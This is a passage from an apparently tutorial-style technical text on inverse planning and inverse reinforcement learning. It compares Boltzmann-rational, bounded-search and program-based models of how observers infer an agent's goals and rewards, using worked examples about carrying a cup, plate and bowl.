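The recursion also shows why the models gave different probabilities at the junction. Ramachandran and Amir calculate Q as if behaviour is perfect after the current step, so having three good paths is no better than having one. The soft version adds (ln 3)/β to the value of going right because there are three ways to continue. Transport researchers predict routes with nearly the same recursion, called *recursive logit*. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of options at the next junction. At full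 strength, the penalty cancels the bonus for the three right-hand paths, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5.

### Near-duplicate options

Counting every path separately makes less sense when some of them are almost the same. Suppose the agent picks up the cup first and can then add the plate and the bowl in either order. If each order counts as a separate trajectory, there are two ways to bring all three objects, and the simple reading makes this outcome about twice as probable as before. The likelihood ratio in favour of "clear the table" then falls from 445 to 223, only because the observer has described the same agent's behaviour in finer detail.

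Economists have known about this *duplicates problem* in Luce's rule since at least 1960. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that it is especially serious for trajectories, because any path through continuous space has endless near-copies. Their alternative, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each trajectory's exponential weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

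P(τ) ∝ exp(−βC(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

The similarity s(τ, τ′) is high when two trajectories have similar features, such as their length or their distance from an obstacle. Trajectories with identical features share the probability of a single option. If the features record which objects the agent moved but not the order, the ratio in the cup example returns to 445.

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on people choosing a route around an obstacle. A control group chose between equally short routes on the left and right, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same two routes plus two more on the right. Luce's rule predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, while LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%.

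The result counts against the Boltzmann model, but the sample was too small to show that LESS was right. The result also doesn't explain why the extra routes had so little effect. People who first picked a side and then a route would behave much as LESS predicts, without judging how similar whole paths were.

The researchers then simulated people with known preferences and tried to recover those preferences from their routes. Inference worked best when the observer's model matched the one that generated the routes, so LESS was better for simulated people who followed LESS and worse for those who followed the Boltzmann rule. The Boltzmann observer learned too little from a route with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one.

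In a final experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. One task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. The arm has too many possible trajectories to sum over, so the program used random samples. With samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, the conclusions drawn from a single demonstration were more consistent across samples under LESS, but with 300 or 1,000 there was no significant difference. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the experiment could measure how consistent the conclusions were but not whether they were accurate.

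LESS also requires the observer to decide which differences matter. If the order in which the agent picks up objects might reveal its goal, treating different orders as the same discards useful evidence.

### When long paths outnumber short ones

The trajectory-level model can stop favouring short behaviour. Each extra step makes a particular path less probable, but there are many more long paths than short ones. If an agent has four possible moves at each step and each move takes one unit of effort, there are at most 4ⁿ paths of n steps. Together they contribute at most (4e^(−β))ⁿ to the sum in the Boltzmann rule, so the sum is guaranteed to be finite if β is greater than ln 4, about 1.39. Below that, whether the sum is finite depends on the layout.

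Suppose the agent stands at the kitchen door with the cup. It can walk in, glance left at a clock, glance right or stand still, and each move takes one unit of effort. The last three prolong the trip, so the sum is finite as long as β is above ln 3, about 1.10. The table shows what happens as β approaches that limit. Its last column compares the goal "check the clock, then go in" with "go in" for an agent that glanced at the clock at least once before entering.

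| β | Average wasted moves, trajectory-level | Average wasted moves, action-level | Trajectory-level ratio for "check the clock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 720 | 1.0 | 1.004 |
| 1 | No valid distribution | 1.1 | None |

At β = 2, a glance at the clock is fairly good evidence that the agent wanted to know the time. At β = 1.1, the model predicts that an agent that only wants to go in will spend hundreds of moves fidgeting and will almost certainly glance at the clock anyway. The action-level model avoids this problem because it always compares walking in with a single wasted move followed by the best way to finish.

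This problem arises in road networks, where drivers can go round in circles, but not in the cup example, because a sum over seven plans is always finite. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) points out that a network with such loops contains infinitely many paths and that the recursive logit model gives each one some probability. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022) notes that the value calculation can have no solution even when every feature of a road makes it less attractive. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) gives an example of this with only three locations besides the destination.

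Limiting the length of the paths makes the sum finite, but this may hide the problem without solving it. With β = 1 and a limit of 100 moves, the model would still predict that an agent at the kitchen door uses most of them. Discounting later costs also works, since *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) reports a proof that the discounted recursion always converges. But *Capturing positive network attributes* casts doubt on whether drivers on ordinary roads discount heavily. Another option is to consider only reasonable paths, but the observer must then decide which paths are reasonable.

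Fitting the costs to real behaviour gives some protection against an infinite sum, but an observer who sets β by hand lacks it. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if all the observed trips end, the best-fitting costs must give a finite sum.

### Setting the rationality parameter

Many researchers simply choose a value for β. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, treats it as a setting for how close to optimal the expert is. If the value is too high, the observer will mistake carelessness for intention. Suppose agents misread the instruction about one time in 100, and their true β is 0.5. About one in 30 of those that understood it will still bring all three objects. An observer who assumes β = 2 will be almost certain that every agent that brings all three misread the instruction, but will be wrong about roughly three-quarters of them.

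Estimating β from the same behaviour as the goal is hard because only the product of β and cost affects the agent's choices. An observer therefore cannot distinguish a highly rational agent playing for low stakes from an erratic agent playing for high stakes, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) instead estimates the product for each person, which is enough to predict more choices of the same kind. To measure β itself, an observer must know some of the costs independently, such as the effort of carrying a bowl.

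Even when the observer knows how much effort each action takes, a single delivery is weak evidence about both β and the goal, since carelessness or a misreading could explain it. An observer can represent this uncertainty by putting a prior on β and averaging the likelihood over it. Suppose 0.5, 1 and 2 are equally probable. Under the simple reading, "all three" then has an average probability of 0.012, and the ratio in favour of "clear the table" is 84 to 1. Fixing β at its average, 1.17, would give about 1,160 to 1. The average likelihood depends mainly on the lowest value of β, since a careless agent is by far the most likely to bring everything by accident. Using a single middling value for an uncertain β therefore makes the observer overconfident.

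Watching the agent when its goal is known helps more. Suppose it ran ten earlier errands, each with two unneeded objects within reach that would have taken 3 units of effort apiece to carry, and it left them behind every time. That makes β = 0.5 improbable, and the likelihood ratio in favour of a misreading rises from 84 to about 930. With prior odds of 100 to 1 against a misreading, its probability rises from 0.46 to 0.90. The evidence carries over only if the agent is equally careful in both settings.

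Even a single agent may need more than one value of β. Zandonati and colleagues' robot system, described earlier, uses two parameters, one for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out. In the cup example, the first covers the decision to bring the plate, and the second covers an unsteady path across the room. With only one parameter, an observer who sees the agent wobble will lower β and then wrongly treat the plate as weaker evidence of a misreading.

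Recent work divides β in other ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard method that gives each demonstrator a separate β, based on a declared level of skill, before fitting the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of the task, to represent what the demonstrator was paying attention to. If a person fails to keep the robot's arm away from a laptop, they may just not have been thinking about the laptop. The robot can ask for another demonstration that focuses on the laptop, and for that demonstration the model gives the laptop feature a high β and the other features a low one.

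### Errors that are not random

Changing β can make an agent more or less erratic but cannot make its mistakes lean in a consistent direction. Critics of the Boltzmann model argue that people's mistakes often have a pattern. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) considers people who act sensibly on false beliefs about how the world works. Suppose the agent thinks the cup is stuck to the plate. It will bring both every time, and each delivery will multiply the odds in favour of "take the cup and the plate" by 21. After three deliveries, the ratio is over 9,000 to 1 in favour of a goal the agent never had. More data would help if the mistakes were random, but here it strengthens the wrong conclusion.

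The paper's solution is to watch people on tasks with known goals, estimate what they believe about the effects of their actions, and use those beliefs to infer their goals on new tasks. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) goes further and treats noisy choice as one case in a broad family of models. In these models, an agent turns observations into beliefs and beliefs into actions, and either step can be biased.

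Learning is another source of patterned errors. An agent new to a kitchen may open every cupboard on its first visit and none on its tenth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality models an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration. It therefore also assumes that the agent's estimate of the reward improves over time.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann rule but lets β vary. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models using people's judgements about which of two answers is better, usually with one β for all the judgements. The paper proposes a lower β where a cognitive bias probably affected the judgement, so that the judgement has less influence on the inferred reward. This limits the damage from a known bias, but someone first has to recognise where it is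 likely to occur.

The best defence of the Boltzmann model is that it describes the observer's ignorance and need not describe how people choose. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all distributions that fit the known facts. The model is therefore reasonable when an observer knows roughly how careful an agent is but nothing about why it makes mistakes. It is a poor choice when the observer knows that the agent has a false belief, is still learning, or stops looking for a better plan too soon.

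## Modelling an agent that plans with limited search

An agent that stops looking for a better plan too soon makes different mistakes from one that slips at random. One hasty decision can send it ten steps in the wrong direction, each taken on purpose. The action-level Boltzmann model would treat these steps as ten separate slips, while a model of limited search treats them as the result of one planning mistake, after which the agent carried out its faulty plan well.

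Such models describe a form of *bounded rationality*, which means pursuing a goal sensibly with limited time, information or computation. For example, someone looking for an office in an unfamiliar building usually heads for a likely corridor and decides where to go next at the end of it, rather than planning the whole route at the entrance.

### Planning a little at a time

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* introduced a method built on this idea, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). The modelled agent looks for a route with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each state it could explore next a score, f, which adds the effort needed to reach that state to an estimate of the effort from there to the goal. The estimate comes from a *heuristic*, which in a maze might count the squares between a position and the goal, ignoring the walls.

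Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest score. The agent in SIPS chooses at random, with

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

where γ sets how noisy the search is. This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but it governs what the agent considers and not what it does.

The agent can explore only a limited number of states before it has to act. This search budget is random too, and averaged 38 states in the main experiments. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its plan to the last state it selected, then searches again. It searches again before getting there only if something unexpected happens on the way.

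Most experiments used γ = 0.1, which makes a state that looks one unit worse than another about 22,000 times less likely to be explored next. The agent's mistakes therefore come mainly from stopping early and following a misleading heuristic. If the goal is just behind a locked door, the square in front of the door looks promising, and the agent may walk all the way there before it realises it needs a key.

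The observer sees only the agent's movements, so it has to infer both the plan and the goal. There are too many possible plans to consider them all, so SIPS uses a *particle filter*, which keeps a collection of guesses about the agent's goal and the plan it might be following. The main experiments used ten guesses for each possible goal. When the agent moves, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It drops guesses with little weight and copies those with a lot. For behaviour with serious mistakes, it also brings back discarded goals and revises plans from the point where they stopped matching what the agent did.

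The program extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. This saves a lot of computation, because the program never has to find a complete plan for every goal in advance.

### Turning back

Suppose the agent is in a corridor between the table and the kitchen, holding the cup. It takes three steps towards the kitchen and then three steps back. The observer wants to know whether the agent wants only the cup or both the cup and the plate. Each step takes one unit of effort, the agent can only go forwards or backwards, and β = 1.

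In the action-level Boltzmann model, a step the wrong way wastes two units, one to take it and one to undo it. The agent steps the right way with probability 0.88 and the wrong way with probability 0.12. The three steps towards the kitchen therefore favour "cup alone" by about 403 to 1. Each step back divides that ratio by 7.4, so after three steps back the path favours neither goal. Either goal then implies three wrong steps, on the way back if the agent wanted only the cup, or on the way out if it wanted both objects.

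In a planning model, the walk contains one mistake whether the agent wants both objects or only the cup. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten agents that want both objects overlook the plate at first and notice it when they replan in the middle of the corridor. Suppose also that one in a hundred agents that want only the cup turn back when they replan there.

| What the agent has done | Odds for "cup alone", errors in acting | Odds for "cup alone", errors in planning |
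|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the kitchen | 403 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| One step back | 55 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Two steps back | 7 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Three steps back | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

The first step back reverses the odds in the planning model. The next two steps add no further evidence, because they belong to the same plan. The odds change slowly in the action-level model, because it assigns a fair probability to an agent undoing any single step for no reason.

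This difference appeared when SIPS was tested in a maze with locked doors, keys and three gems. In one example, the agent wanted the blue gem, which was behind two doors. It took one key, ignored a second, opened the first door and then had to go back for the second key. SIPS first favoured the yellow gem and switched to the blue one when the agent turned back, much as people did. A Boltzmann model kept favouring the yellow gem. In this example, the correlation with people's average judgements was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the Boltzmann model.

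In another example, the agent used its only key on the first door guarding the blue gem and could no longer reach any gem. SIPS still identified the blue gem as the goal, because a short-sighted plan to get closer to it would have led to this failure. The Boltzmann model favoured the red gem throughout. A third method, *plan recognition as planning*, which compares plan lengths as described earlier, went back to rating all three gems equally because no plan could now reach any of them.

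### How well SIPS worked in 2020

Over ten such examples, six of them with mistakes or failures, the correlation with people's judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. The main text of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* gives eight participants, but its supplement gives five. Either way, the sample is tiny, and the researchers chose the examples to contain the kinds of mistake that SIPS represents. The difference is large enough to suggest that people treat turning back as a change of plan, but it does not precisely measure how much better SIPS matches their judgements.

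The researchers also tested accuracy in four domains: a taxi carrying a passenger across a grid, the maze with gems, lettered blocks to be stacked into a word, and an intruder attacking computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of an inefficient course of action.

| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance access | Plan recognition as planning |
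|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Block words | 5 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did badly in the larger domains because it has to calculate the value of acting well from every state, and the researchers stopped the calculation before it finished. The version with advance access did better because it was given the states the agents would visit, which no real observer could know beforehand. In the taxi domain, the only one small enough for the ordinary calculation to finish reliably, the Boltzmann method was more accurate than SIPS, even though the inefficient behaviour in these tests came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes.

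SIPS's main advantage here was speed. In the intrusion domain, after several minutes of preparation for each method, plan recognition as planning took 332 seconds to process each new action, while SIPS took about 4. The accuracy results therefore support limited search as a practical model for large problems, but they do not show that it identifies goals better than a noisy-action model when that model can be run in full.

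SIPS was also fairly accurate when agents did not plan as its model assumed. It ranked the true goal first in 73% of the maze problems and 87% of the block problems when its settings matched the agents', in 58% and 82% when the agents acted by the Boltzmann rule, and in 80% of both when they planned perfectly. Accuracy fell to 43% on block problems when the agents used a very crude heuristic, but a program given that heuristic did no better, because the agents' behaviour was close to random.

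In the most useful test, five people each worked through 30 problems with assigned goals, so there was a true goal to recover, unlike in the maze experiments with animated figures. SIPS ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze, where guessing would give 33%, and 73% of the time with the blocks, where guessing would give 20%. It did this without any information about how these people planned.

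### Inferring how much an agent computes

SIPS fixes the distribution of search budgets in advance. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both this distribution and the rewards from behaviour. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when it can easily find the way. In another maze, the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the agent settles for the blue star.

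If the agent always found the best route, no fixed preference between the stars would explain both choices. The Boltzmann rule doesn't help either, because its probabilities depend on how good each option is, not on how hard it is to find. An observer using that rule might conclude that the agent wanted something different in the second maze.

Many search methods are *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. To find out what an agent would do after 20 steps of search, a program has to pass through the answers after 1 to 19 steps, so testing every budget up to 20 takes no longer than testing 20 alone. The program then averages over the budgets, giving more weight to those that suit the agent or group it is modelling.

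Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. The program inferred these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the simulated agents followed the same model that the program was fitting, so the results show only that the calculation works when its assumptions are true.

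The gains were small or absent when the agents were people. In chess, the program predicted 44.2% of moves when it grouped players by strength, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier approach, which adjusts a different setting of the same search method. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate.

In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. These factors ought to affect how far people think ahead, so the budget was not just absorbing the model's prediction errors. However, all the players were trying to win, so the experiment does not show that estimating a budget helps an observer work out an unknown goal.

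### Explanations written as programs

Rational Inverse Reasoning (RIR), a robot system built by Zandonati and colleagues, explains demonstrations with short programs. Each program takes a description of a scene and returns the goals to achieve, in order if the order matters. For example, the program "put the blue objects on the left" returns different goals for a room with one blue object than for a room with five.

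The vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, proposes several programs. A *task-and-motion planner* then works out how someone could have carried out each one. It first looks for a sequence of operations, such as picking up a box and putting it on a shelf, and then for grasps, positions and paths that make the sequence physically possible.

For each program, the system collects the plans that fit the demonstration and other plans that would have achieved the same goals. It applies the Boltzmann rule to the effort each plan requires. If the demonstrator could have met the program's goals much more easily, the program gets a low score. The system returns the scores to the vision-language model, which proposes better programs. Three rounds worked well, although simple tasks often needed only one.

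In the first version of the system, the cost of a plan was the distance travelled plus 80 for each operation, and β was 0.05. Each additional operation therefore divides a plan's weight by e⁴, or about 55. Picking up an unneeded object and putting it down somewhere else takes two operations, so it divides the weight by about 3,000, even before counting any extra distance. If the object was in the way, every plan has to move it, so moving it doesn't lower a plan's weight relative to the others.

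The researchers tested this version on 35 tasks with coloured shapes on a simulated table, using demonstrations people gave by remote control. The 25 easier tasks included moving the red circle to a corner. The 10 harder ones included moving the shape whose colour differed from the rest to a corner, or moving the circles if there was a triangle and the boxes otherwise. In new scenes, RIR succeeded significantly more often than the baseline methods, which included vision-language models. The scenes were flat arrangements of simple shapes, without the noise and partial views of a real room. The researchers later tested a newer version on a real robot arm.

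Zandonati and colleagues also measured whether an explanation matched the true task, regardless of what happened when the robot acted on it. One demonstration often fits several tasks, so even an ideal observer would sometimes name the wrong one. The researchers therefore compared the system with people, who watched the same videos and described each task in words, first after one demonstration and again after three. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, graded both sets of answers by the same standard. This made the comparison consistent, but the result also depends on which descriptions GPT-4o counted as equivalent.

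One task was to move the smallest object to the middle. The first demonstration happened to show an orange triangle moving there, and RIR's leading explanations were to move the triangle, all orange objects, or the orange triangle. RIR ranked over-specific explanations lower, such as moving all triangles to the middle if there is a red object. All of these explanations fit the demonstration, but none was correct. After three demonstrations in different scenes, RIR put almost all the probability on moving the smallest object by area. Without the planner's feedback, the vision-language model suggested tasks that never happened in the video, such as moving the red circle to the bottom.

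### Checking how much a goal rules out

The planner's samples can easily fail to show how surprising a demonstration would be under a broader goal. If someone keeps a mug upright while carrying it to a coaster, the observer needs to know how often a person would do that unintentionally. A planner instructed to keep the mug upright generates only upright movements, so in its samples the requirement appears to rule nothing out.

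A later version of RIR samples movements that meet a weaker goal and calculates the fraction that also meet the next requirement. It repeats this as the goal goes from putting the mug down, to putting it on the coaster, to keeping it upright as well, then multiplies the fractions.

The cup example shows why small steps help. With β = 1, an observer who samples 100 plans for "cup in the kitchen" will usually find none that bring all three objects, because only 1 in 445 does. But about five will include the plate. If the observer then samples 100 plans that bring the cup and the plate, about five of those will include the bowl. Multiplying 1/21 by 1/21 gives the right answer of about 1 in 445, and each fraction is large enough to estimate from a small sample.

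The later version also compares plans differently. For each plan, it calculates a quantity of the same form as the reference cost F(g) over many ways of carrying the plan out, instead of using the cost of the easiest way. A plan that works with almost any grasp then counts as easier than one that depends on a single lucky movement.

### Where simplicity enters twice

Simplicity affects RIR's conclusions through both the prompt and the likelihood. RIR prompts the vision-language model to write short functions, using the words "Brevity is key". After each round, it uses another prompt to request simpler programs, even when the scores are equal. The likelihood doesn't depend on program length, as in the cup example. It is higher for programs under which the demonstrator wasted little effort and, in the later version, had few other ways to comply.

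These preferences can conflict. "Move the triangle" takes less code than "move the smallest object", which requires comparing sizes. If the smallest object is a triangle and the two programs fit the demonstration equally well, the request for brevity favours the wrong program. More demonstrations can correct this, as they did in the example above.

When a preference of this kind is expressed in a prompt, nobody knows how strong it is, so an observer can't work out how much of the final odds came from the behaviour, as they could with a numerical prior. An explanation that the vision-language model never writes also gets no score. If the later version's optional length penalty is turned on, brevity counts once when the model writes the programs and again when the system ranks them.

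### Goals that are not on a list

SIPS needs a list of possible goals, and RIR gets one from a vision-language model. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people come up with possible goals while watching someone act. In their experiment, 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so each of the 16 scenarios had between 145 and 807 possible words.

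The program extends SIPS with quick guesses based on what the agent has already built. If the blocks so far spell "ink", a simple statistical model of English spelling may produce the guess "pink". The program then checks whether an agent trying to spell "pink" would plausibly have acted this way. If the agent puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to remove the T. At each step, the program generates a few new words, works out how an agent would have planned for each, and discards the words that explain the actions badly.

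This saves a great deal of computation, because the work of checking every goal is proportional to the number of goals, the search budget and the number of steps. Checking 807 words therefore takes 807 times as much work as checking one. The program matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time. Its overlap with people's guesses was then 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. The overlap was 0.31 for a program that considered every word and at most 0.32 for one that made quick guesses without checking them against a planner. The overlap between two random halves of the participants was 0.44. The differences between the programs are modest, but the one that didn't check its guesses did clearly worse in scenarios designed to make an obvious word irrational.

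Suggesting goals after seeing some of the behaviour could make tailor-made explanations look better than they are. Suppose "clear the table" has a prior probability of 1 in 100, but comes to mind half the time when an observer sees the plate move. The observer should still use the prior of 1 in 100, not one half. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore divide each new guess's weight by the probability of suggesting it, so that only the goal's prior and its fit to the actions count. RIR has no such correction, because it is hard to calculate how likely a vision-language model was to write a given program.

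### What a richer planner costs

The observer's own search is also limited, which can distort the evidence. When scoring an explanation, the first version of RIR considered at most five feasible plans and made a limited number of attempts to find physical movements for them. If the planner misses an easy way to achieve a goal, a wasteful demonstration looks more sensible than it was. In the cup example, if the observer's planner fails to find the plan of taking the cup alone, the ratio in favour of "clear the table" falls from 445 to 41 for the same behaviour.

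Modelling planning errors also gives the observer more ways to explain extra work without assuming that the agent misread the instruction. The figure of 445 comes from counting the plate and the bowl as two separate mistakes. But an agent that searches hastily might choose to stack everything and carry the pile, which would explain both at once. If one in a hundred agents that want only the cup do this, the ratio falls to about 82. With prior odds of 100 to 1 against a misreading, the probability that the agent misread the instruction drops from 0.82 to 0.45.

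This may be a fair correction, since real planning mistakes often produce several unnecessary steps. But if only one agent in a hundred plans this way, the likelihood must include that factor of 1/100. An observer who instead assumes, after seeing the behaviour, that this agent is the one in a hundred can make the simple reading fit perfectly, but could do the same for almost any goal and any behaviour. SIPS and the method of Jacob and colleagues avoid this problem for the search budget by averaging over the possible budgets instead of picking the one that best explains the behaviour.

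Modellers have more choice over the heuristic and the search method. The SIPS researchers picked a heuristic to suit each type of problem. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared two search methods, the better-informed A* fitted people's judgements slightly less well than a plain search outwards from the current state. As well as limiting the agent's search, they kept the Boltzmann rule for its actions, with β = 1. Their experiment therefore supports checking goals against some kind of planner, but it does not settle how people think others plan, or whether mistakes come from planning alone.

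An observer can limit this freedom in the same way as for β, by fixing the planner on tasks where the goal is known, as in the chess study.

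## Inferring an unknown reward, and what behaviour cannot settle

The methods above choose between separate goals, either listed in advance or generated by a program along the way. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same calculation over a space of reward functions, which includes cases between "take the cup" and "clear the table". For example, an agent might want the plate in the kitchen enough to carry it when it is going there anyway, but not enough to make a second trip.

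### A posterior over rewards

Suppose the agent certainly wants the cup in the kitchen, and getting the plate or the bowl there is worth w units of effort to it. Carrying either one takes 3 units, so the agent gains w − 3 by bringing it. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the agent brings each extra object with probability 1 / (1 + exp(3 − w)).

| Worth of each extra object, w | Probability of bringing each | Probability of bringing both | Extra objects brought, minus the number expected |
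|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.00225 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The first row is the simple reading. As w grows, the model turns into an agent that clears the table. For a reward function R, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | τ) = P(τ | R) P(R) / ∫ P(τ | R′) P(R′) dR′

where the integral runs over every reward function the observer considers.

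After the agent delivers all three objects, the likelihood keeps rising with w, so the behaviour alone would favour an infinite value, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 2, the most probable w is about 3.3, so the objects were worth slightly more to the agent than the trouble of carrying them. If the standard deviation is 1, the most probable w is about 1.6, so they were not worth the trouble and the agent brought them by mistake.

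Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors over rewards for different problems. If most states hardly matter to the agent, the prior should concentrate near zero. If the agent has a few definite goals, the prior should have one peak at low rewards and another at high ones. In an adventure game, similar situations should have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure from behind a door, it no longer matters whether the door is locked, so the reward should be about the same either way.

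No program can check every reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir use a random walk. The program makes a small change to the current reward function, then keeps or rejects the change depending on how the new function's posterior probability compares with the old one's. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each region of the space of reward functions is proportional to that region's posterior probability. Each comparison requires the best policy for the new reward function, but that policy is usually almost the same as the last one, so the program can adjust the old policy instead of starting again.

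They also prove that a robot taking over the agent's job minimises its expected loss by acting optimally for the average reward under the posterior. If the bowl is worth 5 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, the average is 4, so the robot should spend the 3 units of effort needed to carry it. The average is less useful for explaining behaviour. An observer who reports that the bowl was worth 4 to the agent is certainly wrong, because it was worth either 5 or nothing.

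### Observed minus expected features

With thousands of states, an observer usually builds the reward from a smaller number of *features*, such as the road types and turns in the taxi study. Ziebart and colleagues make the reward of a trajectory a weighted sum of its features, θ·f(τ), and look for the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. A program can start anywhere and climb. The slope of the log-likelihood, or *gradient*, is

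∇ ln P(τ | θ) = f(τ) − E[f(τ′) | θ]

with β absorbed into the weights. The first term is what the agent did, and the second is the average over everything the model predicts it would do with the current weights. If the agent's trajectory has more of a feature than the model expected, the program raises that feature's weight. The last column of the table above is this gradient for the number of extra objects. At w = 0, the model expects 0.09 extra objects and the agent brings 2, so the slope is steep.

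The fitting stops when the expected features match the observed ones. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a robot following the fitted model then earns as much reward on average as the demonstrator, even if the fitted weights are wrong, provided that the true reward depends only on these features. If every fast road in a city is a motorway, the program can attribute the routes to a preference for speed or for motorways and match them equally well, but the wrong choice will lead to errors in a city with slow motorways.

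When outcomes depend on chance, the formula has to separate what the agent chose from what happened to it. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut across the wet floor, where the chance of slipping is 50%, and slips. At β = 1, the shortcut had a probability of 12% under the model, so the expected number of slips was 0.06. Observed minus expected is 0.94, which treats the slip as if the agent had chosen it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) derives an exact gradient that replaces the actual outcome with the average outcome of the chosen action. That gives 0.5 − 0.06, or 0.44. The result is still positive because an agent that risks a slip probably minds slipping less than the model implies.

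### A reward of zero

If the observer assumes that the agent acts optimally, a reward that is always zero explains any behaviour, because every policy then does equally well. Many other reward functions can also make the observed policy optimal, and some of them are useless, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls *degeneracy*.

The remedy proposed there is to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of zero, but it also assumes that the demonstration was excellent. An observer who applies it to an agent that carries all three objects will look for a reward that makes carrying all three far better than anything else, and will never conclude that the agent was careless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar objection to later methods of this kind,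 which treat the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative.

Ramachandran and Amir show that the original algorithm returns the most probable reward function under their posterior, provided that the prior for each state's reward has a sharp peak at zero, the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most of the earlier algorithms also return the most probable reward function under some prior. A rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well therefore serves as a prior, even if its inventors did not describe it as one.

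The zero reward is less of a problem under a noisy model, because it then makes a definite prediction. If neither outcomes nor effort matter to the agent, each of the seven cup plans has a probability of 1/7.

| Explanation | Likelihood if the agent brings only the cup | Likelihood if it brings all three |
|---|---|---|
| "Cup in the kitchen" | 0.907 | 0.00225 |
| Zero reward and zero costs | 0.143 | 0.143 |
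| "Clear the table" | 0 | 1 |

When the agent brings all three objects, the evidence favours the zero reward over the simple reading by 64 to 1, and "clear the table" over the zero reward by 7 to 1. An observer who had not thought of "clear the table" might conclude that the agent was acting at random. If the agent brings everything on five separate occasions, the ratio in favour of "clear the table" over the zero reward grows to 7⁵, or nearly 17,000 to 1.

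The zero reward does this well only because it puts no penalty on carrying. If effort is still penalised and the agent has to move something, an agent that doesn't care about the outcome behaves exactly like one told to "move any object", and it brings all three with a probability of only 0.0008.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Setting every reward and cost to zero gives the same predictions as setting β to zero. As with costs earlier, we can infer only the product of β and the rewards from behaviour, not either one alone. Ziebart and colleagues therefore fixed the cost of motorway driving at its travel time at 65 miles per hour and expressed everything else in seconds. On that scale, each new stretch of road added a cost of 1.4 seconds for the taxi drivers, which made routes with many short stretches less attractive.

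A less obvious ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the additions cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the difference between the potentials at the end and the start. Suppose the kitchen is ten steps to the right of the table, and the agent gains a point for each step to the right and loses one for each step to the left. Any trip from the table to the kitchen earns ten extra points, however much the agent wanders on the way, so it has no reason to choose a different route.

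Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping and rescaling are the only changes to a reward that leave the optimal policy the same in every environment. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent enjoys walking to the right or only wants to reach the kitchen.

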